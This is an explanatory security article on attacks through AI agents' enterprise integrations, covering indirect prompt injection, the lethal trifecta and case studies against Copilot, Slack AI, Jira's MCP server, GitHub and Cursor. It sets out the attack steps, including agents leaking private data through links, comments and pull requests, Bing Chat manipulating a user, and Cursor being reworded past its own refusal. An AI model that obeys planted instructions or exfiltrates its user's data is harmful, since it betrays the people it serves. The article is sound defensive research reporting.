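# Living-off-the-land attacks through AI agents' enterprise integrations

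## How an AI agent comes to hold access that outsiders can misuse

In a living-off-the-land attack, the attacker uses tools and access already present in the victim's systems instead of bringing malware. The term comes from attacks on ordinary computers and networks, but security writers now also apply it to attacks through AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read from and act in other systems. When a company connects an agent to its tickets, chat, documents and code, the agent can search, copy, edit and send material across all of them on request. An outsider who can influence those requests, or who gets hold of the credential the agent uses, may not need malware.

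### Living off the land on ordinary computers

The defining feature of living-off-the-land attacks is the use of existing tools on the system instead of malicious code, according to *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024), a press release from the US National Security Agency. On Windows, the usual tools are PowerShell, a command shell that administrators use to automate their work, and WMI, a built-in interface for querying and managing machines. SecurityWeek's *Living off the AI* uses both as standard examples. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2023), and its partners described a Chinese state-sponsored group that compromised networks with built-in network administration tools. The group's activity blended in with routine Windows traffic and left little in the default logs.

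CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), written by agencies from five countries, gives a fuller account of why intruders use tools already on the system. Intruders save the cost of developing custom tools. The built-in tools carry valid digital signatures, and administrators who fear that security software will block their own work ask for settings that let those tools through. Scanners also have little to detect, because they look for traces of known malware and the intruder has brought none.

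Defenders must therefore judge behaviour against a baseline of normal activity, which many organisations don't have. Even those that do must find a small amount of malicious activity in a very large volume of logs. Service accounts (accounts that belong to programs) and vulnerability scanners make this harder because they routinely perform highly privileged actions that look suspicious but are harmless. CISA's red teams, which attack organisations with their consent, frequently kept undetected access by living off the land, and showed how an adversary could take over a whole Windows domain while spending almost nothing on tools. The agencies concluded that there is no foolproof way to prevent or detect the technique.

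Living-off-the-land attacks abuse more than the tools that ship with Windows. They also use remote-management, patching and device-management software, which can run commands on every machine in a network and needs high privileges to do its job. An AI agent with enterprise integrations is similar. Someone in the company installed it on purpose, it is of little use without broad permissions, and it routinely reads and writes in many systems. The main difference is that a remote-management console accepts commands from whoever logs in to it, whereas an agent accepts them as text.

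Two different kinds of attack have similar names. Researchers used "Living off AI" for a 2025 attack that began with a Jira support ticket. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who use language models running on the victim's own device. In an attack on integrations, it hardly matters where the model runs, because the attacker is targeting the systems the model can reach.

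### Where an agent's permissions come from

An integration, or connector, is an authorised link between an agent and another system, such as Jira, Slack or SharePoint. The agent usually gets its access in one of two ways. Under delegated access, it has the permissions of the person using it, so when a sales manager asks a question, the agent can open whatever the sales manager can open. The agent can instead have a service account with its own permissions, which stay the same whoever is asking.

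Under delegated access, what the agent can reach depends on its user, so a malicious document that achieves nothing when an intern's agent reads it may expose board papers when the finance director's agent does. A service account needs enough access for everyone the agent serves, so it tends to have more than any one of them is allowed. Unless the agent's software checks each user's permissions separately, an employee can get answers drawn from files she could not open herself.

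In both cases the agent shows the other system an access token, a credential that lets software act there. The token's scope is the list of things it allows, such as reading files or creating tickets. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which the receiving system accepts from anyone who presents them. The software vendor FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* explains that a stolen token stays valid for its full lifetime even if the rightful user logs out or changes the password. A thief could use a newly issued 24-hour token for a day, but a five-minute token for five minutes at most. This applies where the receiving system checks only the token itself. A system that checks with the issuer on every call can refuse a revoked token at once. FlowHunt also recommends limiting each token's scope to what the operation needs, but scopes are often coarse. Permission to read files commonly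 covers every file the account can reach, even if the task requires only one.

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, for instance one that searches tickets and one that posts a comment. A tool call goes roughly as follows:

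1. The application that runs the agent gives the model a list of the available tools, with a description of each.
2. The model, which can only produce text, writes out the name of a tool and the arguments for it.
3. The application turns that text into a request and sends it to the MCP server with an access token.
4. The server checks the token, carries out the operation in the other system and returns the result.
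5. The application adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model decides what to do.

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made the protocol stateless, so each request is self-contained and carries the method and tool name in its headers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, a third-party guide to the release candidate, prints a sample request containing a bearer token, the name of a tool that searches issues, the search word "crash", the client application's name and version, and an identifier for tracing the call through other systems. No field records which text led the model to make the call. A server that receives this request can confirm that the token is valid and that its scope covers a search, but it cannot determine whether the search was prompted by the user's question or by a sentence in somebody else's ticket.

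### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will later read, such as somebody else's ticket, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application retrieves outside material, whoever wrote that material can also give the model instructions. The attacker can plant the instructions on a web page or in a code repository for the application to fetch, email them to an assistant that processes mail, or get the user to paste them in.

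The 2023 paper "Not what you've signed up for" demonstrated indirect prompt injection against Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion engines and test applications built for the study on GPT-4. It described an assistant that reads an email, looks up personal data and mails the data out only as a possible scenario. It also reported, from qualitative observation only, that the attacker might not need to script the steps, because a model given a goal could work out the actions itself. If so, the attacker has much less work to do. An intruder on a Windows network has to learn which tools are there and how to use them, while an agent already has a list of its tools and their descriptions.

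A model may follow such text because it has no built-in separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem by comparison with an older flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the data separately so that the database engine never interprets it as a command. Language models have no equivalent. If a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train the model to prioritise its instructions, mark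 which parts are data or try to detect attacks, but the model itself still has no inherent way to separate the two. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

The programmer and writer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, named it after SQL injection, and Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, still held that both problems come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. David C grants that the two flaws can look alike at first, but he calls the comparison dangerous because engineers who assume they are conceptually similar may count on a cure that prompt injection does not have. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, object that the comparison understates the damage. SQL injection mostly stays within the database, whereas the harm from a prompt injection depends on the permissions, tools and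 interfaces of the whole application. They classify the planted text itself as a kind of malware. By that definition, an attack through an agent does bring malware with it, but the malware is ordinary writing and contains no executable file.

Even without a reliable boundary, an attack can fail. Willison notes that models do not behave identically from one run to the next. Defences can also lower the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. But Willison is scornful of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. An attacker can keep rephrasing a failed attempt, and there is no limit to the possible phrasings.

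### The confused deputy and least privilege

A program tricked into misusing its authority is called a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

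Hardy could not find a fault in the compiler's code. The compiler could have checked the file names it received, but users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. The code was correct until somebody added the licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its invoker and its own licence, and could not specify which one it meant to use for a given write. The engineers tried a system call that let a program choose between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

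An agent with a service account closely fits Hardy's story of the confused deputy. Delegated access fits it less well, because the attacker is a third party who wants to borrow the invoking user's authority. Making the agent choose between its own authority and its user's would not stop him. Hardy mentions this variant in passing as a companion problem, the Trojan horse. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Security Best Practices* lists the confused deputy among attacks on MCP proxy servers, and *MCP Security Best Practices*, an independent guide for 2026, attributes the term's return to servers that act as go-betweens for a client, a model and other systems.

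Capabilities would partly protect an agent by limiting its access to what the user hands over for a task. An attacker who planted text could not use the agent to reach any other file, but could still misuse the access the task requires. For example, an agent that must read a ticket and post a reply needs access to both the ticket and the reply box. David C similarly argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

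The standard advice for limiting the impact of misuse is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions between privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone does misuse one. These benefits don't depend on the program behaving well, so the principle suits AI agents, which outsiders can sometimes steer.

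The principle of least privilege, which limits a program to the privileges its job requires, is hard to apply to an AI assistant. A compiler's job is known in advance, while an assistant that answers any question an employee might ask has a job that includes nearly everything the employee can read. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, is also hard to apply. It requires a check of authority on every access, and therefore a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A token identifies an account but not the author of the text that prompted the request. David C reports a proposal, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, to reduce a model's privileges to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only the privileges one would give a stranger. Without such a limit, David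 C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct use of the agent's tools.

### What an attacker needs

An attack by planted instruction requires content that the attacker can write and the agent will read. The agent must also hold permissions that are useful to the attacker. Finally, the attacker needs either an exfiltration channel, meaning any route by which data the agent has read can reach the attacker, or a write action that does harm on its own.

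Under Willison's "lethal trifecta", the best-known version of this list, an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The last condition is easy to meet, because a tool that fetches a web address or loads an image can carry data out, and so can a link that the user clicks. Vendors fixed almost all of the cases Willison had collected by closing such channels. But a user who combines tools from different sources through MCP can recreate all three conditions without noticing, and one MCP server for GitHub met all three by itself. Removing any one condition blocks the theft, so a designer can apply the test without knowing how well the model resists persuasion.

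Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, and the trifecta addresses only release. An agent that can edit a ticketing system can follow a planted instruction to close an urgent incident, overwrite a record or delete a project without any data leaving the company. In November 2025 Willison (2025) acknowledged this gap in *New prompt injection papers* and welcomed Meta's proposed Agents Rule of Two, which allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. "Change state" covers edits and deletions. However, Meta's diagram marks untrustworthy input combined with the power to change state as safe. Willison soon objected, in a correction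 that appears in an online discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, that this pair can do harm even where there is no private data to steal. Some writes also exfiltrate data, as when an agent posts a comment that an outside customer can read.

An attacker can use an agent's permissions by persuading the agent or by stealing its token, as real attackers have done with integration tokens. A thief with the token writes the requests himself and receives the data in the replies, so he needs neither planted text nor a separate channel to get the data out. Better training and content filters don't stop him, because the model isn't involved. The token's scope limits what he can do, and he loses access when the token expires or someone revokes it. However, he must first break in somewhere to get the token, whereas an attacker who plants instructions may need only to send an email or file a ticket.

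## 2023 to 2024: first attacks through workplace assistants

On 16 March 2023 Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails, chats, calendars and documents and drafts text in Word, Outlook and Teams. Customers worried that it might leak data, but Microsoft (2023) assured them that Copilot presents only data the user can already access and relies on the same technology that had protected customer data for years. Slack said much the same about Slack AI, which answers questions about the messages in a workspace. In 2024 researchers got confidential data out of both products, mostly without making the assistants present data their users couldn't already access.

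### Why the permissions assurance was only half the answer

Slack said that when someone asks its assistant a question, ordinary software first fetches the relevant messages, using that person's access control list (the record of what they may read), and then sends them to the language model with the question. It also said that the model keeps nothing between requests and that only the person who asked sees the answer.

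This works well against a curious colleague. Suppose an employee asks the assistant what his manager earns. The search runs with his permissions, so it doesn't return a payroll file he can't open, and the model can't disclose its contents however he words the question. But the protection depends on the permissions being correct. Microsoft told customers in its documentation to set them correctly in services such as SharePoint, because Copilot can surface anything the user has permission to view. If someone shared the payroll file with the whole company by mistake, the employee could already open it, but with the assistant he no longer needs to know where it is.

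An outsider's text passes the same check even when the settings are correct. Suppose a stranger emails the payroll manager. She may read both the email, which is addressed to her, and the payroll file, which she needs for her job. If Copilot retrieves both while answering her, both pass the check and the model receives them together. An instruction planted in the email can then steer an assistant that has her access. Data leaks only when the answer carries part of the file to the stranger, and a check on what she may read doesn't prevent that.

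### The 2023 experiments

Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, so they built a stand-in, a chat application that ran on GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model. It had tools to search, open web pages, read and send email, look up an address book and store notes. The tools returned prepared content and could not reach real systems. The researchers also tested Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in Microsoft's Edge browser, by planting instructions in web pages on their own computers, which exposed no one else. They also tested GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool.

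In one test of the mock application, the model read an email containing a planted instruction, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the instruction to them, so that it could spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. In another, the model saved the instruction in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from those notes, and then it followed the instruction again. The researchers also got the model to fetch new instructions from a simulated attacker's server each time the user asked something.

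Bing Chat had no access to a mailbox, so Greshake and colleagues targeted the user instead. In one session, a researcher posed as a journalist asking about the weather. Bing Chat steered the conversation to his work, got him to give his name, and then urged him to follow a link containing it. The planted text contained no instructions on how to persuade him. Bing Chat also promoted phishing links and gave false summaries of search results. GitHub Copilot was harder to manipulate. Planted comments could change its suggestions, but they were much less effective inside larger programs.

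Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates and left the measurement to later work, explaining that the outcome of a long conversation depends on what the user asks and how convincing the model is. They reported that their instructions often worked on the first attempt, and that Bing Chat followed some instructions when they came from a web page, even though its filters blocked the same instructions when a user typed them. They disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft.

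### Living off Microsoft Copilot

On 8 August 2024, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity and a former Microsoft security architect, showed attacks on the real Copilot at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. The talk was called "Living off Microsoft Copilot". Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists six demonstrations. In three, the attacker starts outside the company, and the other three are "post-compromise", meaning the attacker already controls an employee's account.

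An outsider could take control of an employee's Copilot with a single email, Teams message or calendar invitation, according to Zenity Labs' *A Summary of Zenity Research Published at BlackHat 2024* (2024). Zenity called this "remote copilot execution", after remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on someone else's machine. Copilot acted with the permissions of the employee who received the message. In one demonstration it searched for sensitive data, analysed it and leaked it through Bing search results. Willison, in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, a post about Zenity's page, adds that the victim set off a data-theft attack by asking Copilot to summarise an email containing hidden text. Microsoft's documentation already listed web search as a way for data to leave Microsoft 365. When the feature was on, Copilot sent Bing short queries that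 could draw on the company's data.

*Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes another demonstration, a payment fraud that takes no data. The attacker emails an employee and presents his own bank details as those of a trusted business partner. When the employee later asks Copilot where to send a payment, Copilot gives her the attacker's account. In Zenity's version, the answer still cited the original files, so an employee who glanced at the references would have had no reason to doubt it. Copilot did not move the money itself, so the fraud worked only if the employee made the payment. In the remaining attack by an outsider, Copilot directed its user to a phishing site.

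The post-compromise demonstrations used LOLCopilot, which Zenity released with the talk so that companies could test their own defences. The tool operates Copilot through a programming interface from an account the attacker has already taken over. One module finds the account's closest collaborators, its documents and its password-reset emails. Another looks up the latest exchange with each collaborator and has Copilot draft them a phishing message in the account owner's style. Bargury, Sharbat and colleagues (2024) said in *Living off Microsoft Copilot* that the tool worked with the default settings in any organisation that had Copilot enabled.

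An intruder using LOLCopilot sends requests to Copilot himself, so nobody needs to plant an instruction. He could read the mailbox by hand, so the tool mainly saves him time and writes more convincing messages. Zenity claimed that it also made him harder to notice, because Copilot could retrieve sensitive content without triggering data loss prevention software, which is meant to stop such content from leaving. Lazzaro reported that Copilot had also relayed information the user had no permission to view. Zenity did not claim this in its own descriptions. It described bypassing controls on the handling and monitoring of sensitive files, which is compatible with Microsoft's assurance about permissions.

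Lazzaro reports that Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response told *Wired* the company appreciated the findings and was working with Bargury to address them. According to Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, Microsoft said it had dealt with such attacks through safety filters, but Bargury maintained that models were still susceptible. He gave the company some credit, saying his team had found ten security mechanisms inside Copilot that scanned inputs, outputs and many of the steps between. In its summary of the research, Zenity thanked Microsoft's security teams but listed no fix for any particular demonstration.

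### The Slack AI case

Less than two weeks later the security company PromptArmor showed how a member of a Slack workspace could steal a secret from a private channel he could not open. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* uses the example of a developer who keeps an API key, a password for software, in a private channel with no other members. The attack runs as follows:

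1. The attacker creates a public channel, with himself as the only member, and posts a message containing a planted instruction.
2. The developer asks Slack AI for her key. Slack AI searches her private channels and every public channel in the workspace, including those she never joined.
3. The search returns her message and the attacker's message, and the model receives both.
4. The model follows the planted instruction. Instead of the key, the developer sees an apparent error and a link for logging in again, and the address behind the link contains the key.
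5. She clicks, her browser sends the address to the attacker's server, and he reads the key in the server's log.

The software stayed within the developer's permissions at every step. She was entitled to read both messages, and only she saw the answer, as Slack had promised. The attacker did not need to know what was in the private channel, but the attack depended on the developer asking for the key and then clicking the link.

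Even if she had become suspicious, she would have had little evidence of the attack. Slack AI cited only her private channel as the source of its answer, and the attacker's message was not on the first page of search results. In a related test, where the planted instruction produced an ordinary phishing link, Slack AI cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random.

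PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024, the same day Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files as well as messages. The change worried the researchers more, because an outsider with no Slack account might now plant an instruction in a PDF that an employee downloaded and then uploaded to Slack. They thought this was very likely to work, but they had finished their tests before the change and did not try it.

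Slack answered on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said that any member of a workspace can search and view messages in public channels, and that this was intended. That explains how the attacker's message reached the developer's session, but does not address the key, which was in a private channel. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack (2024) dated its patch to the same day. The company gave no technical details in its statement. It described the problem as phishing by someone with an existing account in the same workspace, "under very limited and specific circumstances", and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

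### The Copilot email chain

On 24 August 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger made public an attack on Microsoft Copilot, which he explained in *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The attacker sends the victim an email, or shares a document with her, containing a planted instruction. When she asks Copilot about the email or document, Copilot follows the instruction and searches her other emails and documents, using her permissions and without asking her first. In one test, Copilot searched for Slack confirmation codes because an email it was analysing contained an instruction to do so. An attacker could therefore choose what to steal, even if the victim never asked for that information, provided she asked Copilot about the attacker's email or document.

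To get the data out, Rehberger had Copilot put it into a link, encoded in characters that a model can write but the screen does not display. The link looked harmless, but if the victim clicked it, her browser sent the hidden text to the attacker's server, where the attacker could decode it. Rehberger used a link because Microsoft had already fixed an easier way to get data out. He had found in 2023 that Bing Chat would load images from outside addresses without a click.

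Rehberger reported the invisible characters to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and the company closed the case the next day as low severity. He objected that although the characters only hide text on their own, they could matter a good deal as part of a longer attack. On 10 February he submitted the full attack chain, with sales figures as the stolen data, and Microsoft opened an internal case three days later. In April it asked him to wait until the end of May for a fix, and in mid-May it was still working on one. By 2 July the attack no longer worked for him.

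Rehberger had recommended that Copilot stop displaying the hidden characters and, preferably, clickable links, and that it not call tools automatically while prompt injection remained unsolved. Microsoft did not answer when he asked which measures it had taken. He observed that Copilot had stopped displaying links some months earlier, which would break the chain. Planted instructions could still influence its answers.

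### What was left after the fixes

In these cases the assistants mostly found information and passed it on. Bargury said that he could control any action Copilot performed for its user, but his demonstrations of outside attacks ended in a leak, a false answer or a visit to a phishing site. The victim usually also had to ask a question, click a link or make a payment. The researchers staged the attacks themselves and, like Greshake and colleagues, published no success rates, so a company cannot learn from the demonstrations how often an ordinary employee would have lost data. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found that early attacks had only three stages (getting the malicious text to the model, overcoming its safeguards and doing the harm), while recent ones typically had five.

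The requirement for a click was the least durable of these limits. It depended on the ways of sending data out that were available in 2024, and EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, needed no click. Rehberger returned to Copilot in 2026 with Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, where he argued that the channel for sending data out is the only part of the system a vendor can realistically control, which is why most fixes concentrate on it.

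Both companies still give the original assurance. Microsoft's appears in a 2026 copy of its documentation, and Slack's appears on its help pages, which now also list "guardrails" intended to reduce the risk of misuse.

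## Mid-2025: support tickets, emails and code issues as a way in

In 2024, an attacker who steered a workplace assistant still had to get the data out, usually through a link, an image or a web search. A vendor could close such a route without customers losing much. In 2025, companies began connecting agents to their business systems through MCP servers that could write as well as read. An agent that can comment on a support ticket can put confidential data in the comment. If the attacker filed the ticket, he can read the comment in the company's own support portal and needs no server to collect the data. The vendor cannot simply remove the comment tool, because customers connect agents partly to reply to tickets.

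Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira and the document system Confluence, released its MCP server in May 2025. Atlassian said at launch that customers could use the server from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to summarise tickets and pages, create new ones in bulk and carry out several steps from one request. Users connected through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one program to act for them in another, and the server respected the customer's existing permissions. Atlassian promised that data would stay "secure and within permissioned boundaries". A month later, researchers at the network security company Cato Networks showed how an outsider could obtain internal data through the server without breaking any of those permissions.

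### Cato's support ticket

The attack that Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol*, published on 19 June goes through Jira Service Management, the version of Jira that companies use as a help desk. Customers file requests on a web portal and read the replies there. Staff handle the requests inside Jira, where they can see far more than any customer can. In the demonstration, a support engineer used Claude Sonnet, connected to Atlassian's MCP server, to help with incoming tickets:

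1. The outsider files a ticket that contains a planted instruction. The portal exists to take requests from outsiders, so she has permission to write there and Jira accepts the ticket.
2. The engineer asks Claude to process the ticket. He has authorised Claude to act for him, and the MCP server accepts his access token.
3. Claude opens the ticket with the engineer's permissions. Jira confirms that he may read it.
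4. Claude follows the planted instruction and collects details of other tickets. Jira confirms that the engineer may read those as well.
5. Claude posts the details as a reply on the outsider's ticket. Jira confirms that the engineer may reply to customers.
6. The outsider opens her own ticket on the portal and reads the reply. The portal confirms that the ticket is hers.

Cato's researchers did not list the individual checks, which follow from Atlassian's statement that the server respects existing permissions. They stressed that the outsider never touched the MCP server and that the engineer unknowingly acted as her proxy. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the planted instruction asked for data from all other support tickets. The entry refers to a victim organisation and a ticket filed on that organisation's public portal, as if Cato had attacked a real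 company, but Cato described only a demonstration. Cato separately remarked that an ordinary web search turns up many such portals.

A limitation of Atlassian's comment tool would have made the last steps easier. Jira Service Management distinguishes public replies, which go to the customer, from internal notes, which only staff can see. In March 2026 an Atlassian customer complained in *MCP Server for JSM* (Dejan, 2026) that the MCP server could not write internal notes. Every comment his company's agent wrote went to the company's own customer and triggered an email notification. The undated forum post *Claude MCP enhancement* explains that the tool used Jira's general interface for comments, which cannot mark a comment as internal, and ignored any visibility setting. If the tool worked the same way in June 2025, an engineer might have allowed Claude to comment on a ticket believing that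 only colleagues would see the comment, and deleting it would not have recalled the email.

Like the researchers of 2024, Cato published no success rate. It also did not report how many attempts the demonstration took, and it is unclear from its written account whether Claude asked the engineer to approve the search or the reply.

### The partner-portal scenario

The same researchers also described a more damaging attack, but did not carry it out. In their scenario, a business partner of Company A is allowed to file enhancement requests through Jira Service Management. An attacker takes over the partner's email account and files a request containing a planted instruction. When a product manager answers it with an automatic reply, the agent also adds a comment to every open Jira issue, linking to what appears to be an internal Confluence page. The next day a quality assurance engineer clicks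 the link, sees nothing useful and closes the page. By then the page has installed malware on her machine, and the attacker uses her credentials to move through the company's network.

The early part of this scenario is credible, because an agent that can post one comment for an attacker can probably post a hundred. Opening a web page does not normally install software, so the later part also requires a flaw in the engineer's browser or some way to get her to run a file, and Cato supplied neither. From that point on, the attacker would be using conventional malware rather than living off the land. The scenario is still useful for showing that an agent's write access can spread an attack inside a company, where colleagues trust a link in Jira more than one in a stranger's email.

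Cato called the technique "Living off AI". Bargury had titled his Black Hat talk "Living off Microsoft Copilot" ten months earlier, but Cato applied its name to any environment in which an AI system acts on untrusted input without isolating it. That definition doesn't require the attack to use tools already in place, so it covers nearly every indirect prompt injection.

Cato, which sells software to address the risk it named, recommended that customers use it to block, or raise an alert on, remote MCP calls that create, add or edit anything. Blocking would have stopped both the reply to the outsider and the comments in the partner scenario, but it would also have disabled the write functions that Atlassian had just introduced. An alert would have kept those functions, but the security team might have read it after the data had gone. A rule that checks only the type of call also cannot distinguish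 a helpful reply from one that contains other customers' tickets.

### Atlassian's response

Atlassian does not appear to have answered Cato publicly. Infosecurity Magazine's report, *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*, contained no comment from the company. In a blog post written the same day, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol*, Willison (2025) could not tell whether Atlassian had issued any fix and doubted that there was much it could fix. He considers a single MCP server that supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta insecure by design. He recommended blocking exfiltration by having a person confirm any reply that an attacker might see before the server posts it.

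Atlassian's closest thing to a response is an undated note warning customers that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and that an attacker could embed a command in a document or web page. The note does not mention Cato or support tickets. Atlassian described connecting an MCP client as the customer's own choice and suggested four precautions: give the agent the least access it needs, have a person approve any action that changes data, vet every source of tools, and log what the agent does. Requiring approval would have given a customer a chance to stop Cato's attack at step 5. But customers had to arrange this themselves, and the launch announcement had told them they could "rest easy" about permissions.

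Atlassian later added more specific controls. According to its developer changelog (Atlassian, 2026), on 29 September 2026 administrators gained a setting that governs what outside AI tools may read and write in Jira and Confluence through MCP. They can vary it by application, space and data sensitivity. Atlassian also sorted its newer tools into separate read and write groups, which administrators enable. It did not connect either change with Cato's report from fifteen months earlier. By September 2026, PromptArmor had also extracted Jira and Confluence data from Rovo, Atlassian's own assistant.

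### Public and private data in one account

In Cato's demonstration, the outsider used the same system to submit her instruction and retrieve the data. Three weeks earlier, Invariant Labs, a research company in Zurich, had demonstrated the same kind of attack on GitHub, where developers store code. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The owner often has private repositories too, and if he connects an agent to his account through GitHub's MCP server, the agent can access both.

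In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories, then filed an issue containing a planted instruction. The account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. Claude read the instruction, opened the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change), which was public because the game's repository was public. The pull request included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and his salary.

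Invariant Labs said that GitHub's server code contained no flaw and that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by changing it. The server had done what an authorised user's agent requested. Better training did not seem to be the answer either, because the attack had worked on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, with what the researchers considered a fairly simple instruction. They proposed that software outside the model should limit an agent to one repository per session. An agent that had read issues in the Pac-Man repository could then not open a private one. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, but the rule is sensible and easy to check, because each tool call names its repository. It would hinder developers whose work spans several repositories. It would also protect a help desk less, because the outsider's ticket and everyone else's tickets may all belong to the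 same project.

The owner could have noticed the attack, because Claude Desktop, the application used in the test, asks by default for approval of each tool call. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that careful developers could avoid the attack by checking these requests, but Invariant's researchers suspected that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

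In July, researchers at General Analysis described a similar attack on databases hosted by Supabase, a service popular with solo developers. Suppose an application stores its customers' support messages in such a database, and an attacker posing as a customer sends a message containing an instruction for an AI agent. The developer then asks the code editor Cursor, whose built-in agent is connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server, to list the latest tickets. The agent follows the attacker's instruction and copies private data from elsewhere in the database into the support ticket, where the attacker can read it.

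The agent had more authority here than in the Jira and GitHub attacks. Supabase databases can use row-level security, rules that decide which rows of a table each user may see. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison (2025) quotes General Analysis as saying that the agent connected with a service role, which those rules do not restrict. The agent could therefore read every customer's rows, regardless of who wrote the text that prompted the query, whereas an ordinary customer's login would have returned only that customer's rows.

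Supabase contested part of this account. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), published in September, denied that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, because the database still enforces the rules, but conceded that an MCP server may run with higher privileges, as the one in this case did. The disagreement is therefore about wording rather than facts. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, but General Analysis had only described a scenario and had not claimed that any customer's data had leaked.

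Supabase reported that it had wrapped database query results in warnings telling the model not to obey instructions inside them, and had tested these warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also experimented with using a language model to spot dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase also offered a read-only mode, which blocks all changes to the database and so would have prevented the agent from writing the stolen data into the ticket. It still considered prompt injection the main danger in that mode. Its firmest advice was never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live data of real customers, and to use test databases or anonymised copies instead. That advice works for developers building an application, but it does not help support engineers, who have to work with real customers' tickets.

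### From a ticket to a developer's laptop

Supabase had good reason not to rely on read-only mode, because Cursor can also make web requests. An agent that cannot write to the database may still be able to send out what it reads. On 1 August, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published an attack that used Cursor's own tools in this way. In *AgentFlayer*, the attacker plants an instruction in a Jira ticket, and the data comes from the files of the developer who asks Cursor for help with the ticket.

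An outsider may not need access to Jira. Many companies receive support emails through Zendesk, a customer service system, and automatically copy them into Jira, so anyone who writes to the support address can get text into a developer's list of tickets. Zenity described this route but began its tests with the ticket already in Jira.

Cursor first refused the ticket's request to find secret keys in the developer's code repository, because exposing them would be bad practice. Zenity reworded the request so that it no longer mentioned keys, and Cursor found a login token and sent it out. The researchers got data out in two ways, through a comment on the Jira ticket and through a web request to an address they had chosen. The comment would reach an outsider directly if the company's software also copied Jira comments back to Zendesk. The attack could run without the developer's involvement only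 if she had switched on auto-run, which lets Cursor act without asking for approval. Zenity considered auto-run common because approving every call is tiring.

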